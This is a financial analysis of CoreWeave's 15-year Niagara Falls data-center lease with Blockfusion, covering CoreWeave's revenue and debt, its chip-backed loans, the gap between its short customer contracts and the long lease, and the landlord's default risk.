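CoreWeave can easily afford the Niagara Falls rent now. Blockfusion estimated in June 2026 that all 85 MW would cost CoreWeave about $187 million a year on average, which is 1.4% of the revenue CoreWeave expects for 2026. But a 15-year lease will outlast most of CoreWeave's current customer contracts and all of its current chips. CoreWeave also loses money and borrows heavily, and its unsecured bonds trade at prices that imply a serious risk of default.

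### From mining ether to renting out AI chips

Three commodity traders founded CoreWeave in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, to mine ether. They mined with graphics chips, which, unlike bitcoin mining machines, can do many other jobs. When the price of ether crashed in 2018, they started renting their chips to visual effects studios and AI researchers. They already had this rental business when Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Michael Intrator, one of the three founders, is still chief executive.

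CoreWeave now rents buildings for 10 to 15 years, buys Nvidia chips mostly with borrowed money, and sells computing under contracts that usually last two to six years. It depends on a few customers. Microsoft supplied 62% of revenue in 2024, and OpenAI had committed up to $22.4 billion by September 2025. Meta has since become at least as important. In April 2026, Meta signed a $21 billion deal running from 2027 to 2032, which took its total commitment above $35 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Each customer's current share of revenue is unconfirmed.

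Niagara Falls is a small site for CoreWeave. At the end of September 2025, the company had about 590 MW in use and 2,900 MW under contract. It has signed more leases since then, so the 85 MW at Niagara Falls is probably less than 3% of its contracted power, and the first 25 MW less than 1%. Blockfusion has no other AI tenant, so if the two companies ever renegotiate, CoreWeave will find it much easier to walk away.

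### Where a dollar goes

Suppose that an AI developer pays CoreWeave one dollar for computing at Niagara Falls. CoreWeave has not published accounts for individual sites, but company-wide figures allow a rough estimate of who would get the money:

| Use of the money | Per MW a year | Share of each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Rent to North East Data | $2.2 million | 23 cents |
| Electricity | $0.6 million | 7 cents |
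| Repaying the loan for the chips, with interest | $5.3 million | 56 cents |
| Staff, repairs, network, head office and any profit | $1.4 million | 14 cents |

CoreWeave took in $1.4 billion from July to September 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Four times that, divided by the 590 MW then in use, gives the total of $9.5 million per MW. The loan row assumes $27.5 million of chips and other equipment per MW, which is Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave's site in Marble, North Carolina, minus the cost of a building like Blockfusion's. It also assumes that CoreWeave borrows 90% of that amount and repays it over six years at 7.6%. Newer chips cost more but also bring in more revenue, so the shares are probably more reliable than the dollar amounts.

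The lenders would therefore get more than twice as much as the landlord. Filling 85 MW would also require about $2.3 billion of equipment, more than 2.5 times what Blockfusion expects to spend on the buildings.

### The latest results

CoreWeave's revenue and interest payments are both growing very quickly. The figures for the latest quarter come mainly from the company's results release, as reported in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), and those for April to June from Fortune (2026).

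| | July to Sept 2025 | April to June 2026 | July to Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Net interest | $311 million | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $626 million | $709 million |
| Interest per dollar of revenue | 23 cents | 25 cents | 23 cents |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 8 cents | 24 cents | 19 cents |
| Contracted future sales | $56 billion | $104 billion | $132 billion |

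Interest has taken about the same share of CoreWeave's revenue throughout, so by this measure its debt burden has neither eased nor worsened. But its operating income in the latest quarter was only $207 million, according to 中财网's *Meta合同支撑CoreWeave 45亿贷款测试AI融资能力* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, and its interest was about four times that.

Some of CoreWeave's loss comes from growth. It has to pay for chips and buildings before they bring in revenue. It plans to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion. It could probably reduce its losses by building less, but then it could not deliver everything it has already sold.

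CoreWeave owed $47.5 billion at the end of September, excluding most of its future rent. A company generally records a lease as a liability only when the landlord hands over the space, so the Niagara Falls lease should appear only in the notes to CoreWeave's accounts for now. In September 2025, CoreWeave had committed to pay about $34 billion on leases that had not yet started. The quarterly report for September 2026 should contain a newer figure, probably a much higher one.

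### Loans secured on chips and contracts

CoreWeave borrows only part of this money on its own credit. For a large customer contract, it usually sets up a subsidiary that buys the chips and borrows most of the cost. Lenders provide the money in stages as the subsidiary buys equipment, which is why CoreWeave calls these delayed draw term loans. The customer's payments repay the loan, and if those payments stop, the lenders can take the chips.

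In August 2023, such loans were new enough for Reuters' *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips* to call the collateral unusual. CoreWeave has now arranged about $31 billion of them, although it has not drawn the full amount and has repaid some:

| Date | Size | What is known about the security |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Up to $2.3 billion | Nvidia H100 chips |
| May 2024 | Up to $7.6 billion | Specific customer contracts |
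| July 2025 | Up to $2.6 billion | Terms mention OpenAI by name |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | CoreWeave blacked out the customer's name |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Contracts averaging about three years |
| December 2026 | $4.35 billion | Chips for a Meta contract |

Bloomberg reported on 30 November that banks had begun selling CoreWeave's latest loan, of $4.3 billion, to investors (Voltgrid News, *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract*, 2026). Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, so CoreWeave could borrow slightly more at a slightly lower rate. The final rate was 3 percentage points above the benchmark, a quarter of a point below the opening offer (金融界, *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价*, 2026).

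The Meta contract greatly reduces CoreWeave's borrowing costs. Early terms for the new $4.35 billion loan implied a yield of about 7.6%, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 yielded about 16%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). That gap is worth more than $350 million a year. The loan has an investment-grade rating because lenders are relying mainly on Meta. CoreWeave's own ratings were three or four steps below investment grade in February 2026, according to BondbloX, and all three main agencies still rated it as junk in late November.

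Even with Meta's backing, CoreWeave paid more to borrow than before. The floating-rate part of the March loan, described in Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), costs 2.25 percentage points above its benchmark. The two loans differ in size and collateral, but a rise of three-quarters of a point in eight months suggests lenders have become more cautious.

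Because CoreWeave borrows this way, it can probably finance chips for Niagara Falls cheaply only if it has a customer with good credit for that site, and none has been announced. Under the take-or-pay terms in the June letter, it would owe the rent even without a customer, but an empty building would give it a strong reason to look for a way out of the lease.

Blockfusion also risks being paid after CoreWeave's lenders. Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026), an investment newsletter, interprets the filed loan agreements as giving lenders the first claim on cash from each deal. Loans like these often let the borrower pay for space and power first, since the chips earn nothing without them, but it is unclear whether CoreWeave's loans do. If the lenders are paid first, Blockfusion's rent would depend on what is left over and on CoreWeave's other income.

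The lenders would still have some reason to see the rent paid. If CoreWeave got into trouble while a good customer was using the Niagara Falls data center, the lenders could lose months of income by moving thousands of liquid-cooled servers elsewhere. They would have much less reason to see the rent paid once they had recovered their money or the customer had left.

### A 15-year lease and shorter contracts

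If Blockfusion hands over the first tranche in mid-2028, that tranche's 15-year term will run until mid-2043. Meta's current contracts end in December 2031 and December 2032, so even the later one would cover less than a third of the term. Customers on three-year contracts would have to renew four times to cover the full term, or CoreWeave would have to replace them.

The chips will not last as long as the lease either. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts, which some critics think is too long because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. It would therefore need to fill the halls with servers two or three times during the lease, at about $2.3 billion each time at today's prices. The building may also become outdated, since Blockfusion plans racks of up to 200 kilowatts and Nvidia announced a 600-kilowatt design in 2025. CoreWeave could rent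 the space to customers who don't need the densest equipment, though probably at a lower price.

Companies have long failed by taking on long leases while selling to customers on short terms. The office company WeWork took long leases, rented out desks for months at a time, and used bankruptcy in 2023 to escape many of its leases. CoreWeave is in a better position because its customers commit for years. But its lenders have started to accept a similar mismatch. The August 2026 loan runs for about five years and the contracts behind it for about three, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. The lenders are betting that CoreWeave can rent out the same chips again for the last two years.

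### Why demand may be enough

That bet looks reasonable at current prices. Intrator said in August 2026 that CoreWeave's capacity was sold out, with its newest chips renting at record prices and older ones at prices last seen years ago. He has an interest in saying so, but revenue grew 42% in the next quarter and contracted sales rose by $28 billion. If AI developers still want chips from 2022, the six-year accounting life may be too short.

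CoreWeave can also survive a large fall in prices once it has repaid the loan on a set of chips. On the estimates above, rent and electricity cost about $2.8 million per MW a year, against revenue of $9.5 million. Prices could therefore fall by about 70% before CoreWeave would save money by shutting the chips down, or somewhat less after staff and repair costs. The riskiest period is the first five or six years, when loan payments take more than half of the revenue, though that is also when a customer contract is most likely to be in place.

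Contracted sales of $132 billion are nearly three times CoreWeave's debt. Customers have also begun to pay earlier. They advanced $2.1 billion in the third quarter, and CoreWeave expects about $9 billion of prepayments, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Nvidia also agreed in September 2025 to buy, through April 2032, capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

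The long lease may also be an asset to CoreWeave. Developers are waiting years for grid connections in New York, so a powered building whose rent rises by less than 3% a year could be cheap by the mid-2030s. CoreWeave would then want to keep it even if it had to find new customers.

### Why it may not be

CoreWeave will earn the $132 billion only if it delivers computing, and to do that it must first buy more chips and open more buildings. Cape Fear Advisors point out that a customer's duty to pay depends on that delivery, and that customers have most of the options if CoreWeave is late. One of CoreWeave's landlords delayed it in 2025. Prepayments help now, but CoreWeave can't use them for rent in 2031 if it has already spent them on chips.

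CoreWeave also depends on lenders' willingness to keep funding it. In the third quarter, it spent $7.5 billion more than its operations brought in. In its second-quarter release, *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*, the company reported raising more than $10 billion from unsecured and convertible debt. In *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, Dina (2026) reports that by November the company had ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being, and quotes an analyst calling it "a structurally challenged business". With unsecured yields around 16%, it could hardly have borrowed much more that way.

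Those yields matter to Blockfusion because its claim for future rent would probably rank alongside the unsecured bonds if CoreWeave went bankrupt. The $4.35 billion loan to the Meta subsidiary is a poor guide to the landlord's risk. In late November the 2032 bonds traded below 75 cents on the dollar, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. CoreWeave's shares had fallen about 70% since May.

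The bonds yielded about 12 percentage points more than safe US debt. If investors expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, a rough calculation shows that this extra yield compensates them for about a 20% chance of default each year (12 ÷ 0.6). The real chance is lower, because part of the extra yield compensates investors for taking the risk and for owning bonds that are hard to sell. Historically, only about 1% to 2% of companies with CoreWeave's credit ratings have defaulted each year.

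The truth is probably between the two. Even with a 5% chance of default each year, CoreWeave would have slightly more than a 50% chance of defaulting at some point in 15 years. Blockfusion would not necessarily lose its tenant in a default, but a lender should treat the $2.8 billion of rent as less certain than if Meta or Microsoft had promised it.

OpenAI, one of CoreWeave's customers, loses money and relies on investors to meet its commitments, so it could ask CoreWeave for easier terms in a downturn. Meta and Microsoft, which are also customers, can pay, but both are building their own data centers and may not need to renew. CoreWeave would then have to find new customers for older chips while its competitors were looking for customers too.

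### Who else stands behind the rent

It is not yet clear which CoreWeave company signed the lease. dpa-AFX named CoreWeave, Inc., the listed parent, but news reports often name the parent when a subsidiary signed the contract. If the tenant is a subsidiary, Blockfusion would need a guarantee from the parent just to be as well protected as it would be with the parent as tenant. Any guarantee or deposit should appear in the lease, and neither company has disclosed one.

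The value of a guarantee from CoreWeave, Inc. would also depend on CoreWeave's own credit. TeraWulf has much stronger protection on its Fluidstack leases, where the $3.2 billion Google guarantee that Cooley reported covers almost five years of rent. If Fluidstack fails, TeraWulf's lenders can seek payment from one of the richest companies in the world. In return, Google received rights to buy about 14% of TeraWulf.

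At Niagara Falls, the same cover would be a little under five years of rent, or about $890 million. That is almost exactly what Blockfusion expects to spend on the first 85 MW, so a bank could lend most of the construction cost without worrying much about whether CoreWeave will pay its rent. A letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the tenant does not, would be a cheaper alternative. One covering the first year's rent would be worth about $154 million, enough to pay the interest while Blockfusion looked for a new tenant but not to repay the loan.

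Blockfusion was probably not in a strong position to demand either. It had a small site, no experience and a merger to close, and CoreWeave had many other landlords to choose from. Nvidia is the most plausible outside guarantor, because it owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips, but there is no sign that it is involved at Niagara Falls.

### If lenders turn against AI

The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread. CoreWeave fits the description fairly well. Nvidia is its supplier, shareholder and customer of last resort, so a fall in demand for AI computing would hurt CoreWeave and weaken one of its main supporters at the same time.

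CoreWeave had raised $29 billion of debt in 2026 before its latest Meta loan. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds and were competing for some of the same investors. If those investors became nervous, CoreWeave would find it harder to buy chips for new sites and would probably give priority to large campuses with customers waiting.

A bad year in the credit markets could hurt Blockfusion sooner than CoreWeave. CoreWeave has contracts, cash coming in and lenders with a stake in keeping it going. Blockfusion still has to borrow most of its $900 million, so a credit shortage could stop construction before CoreWeave owes any rent.
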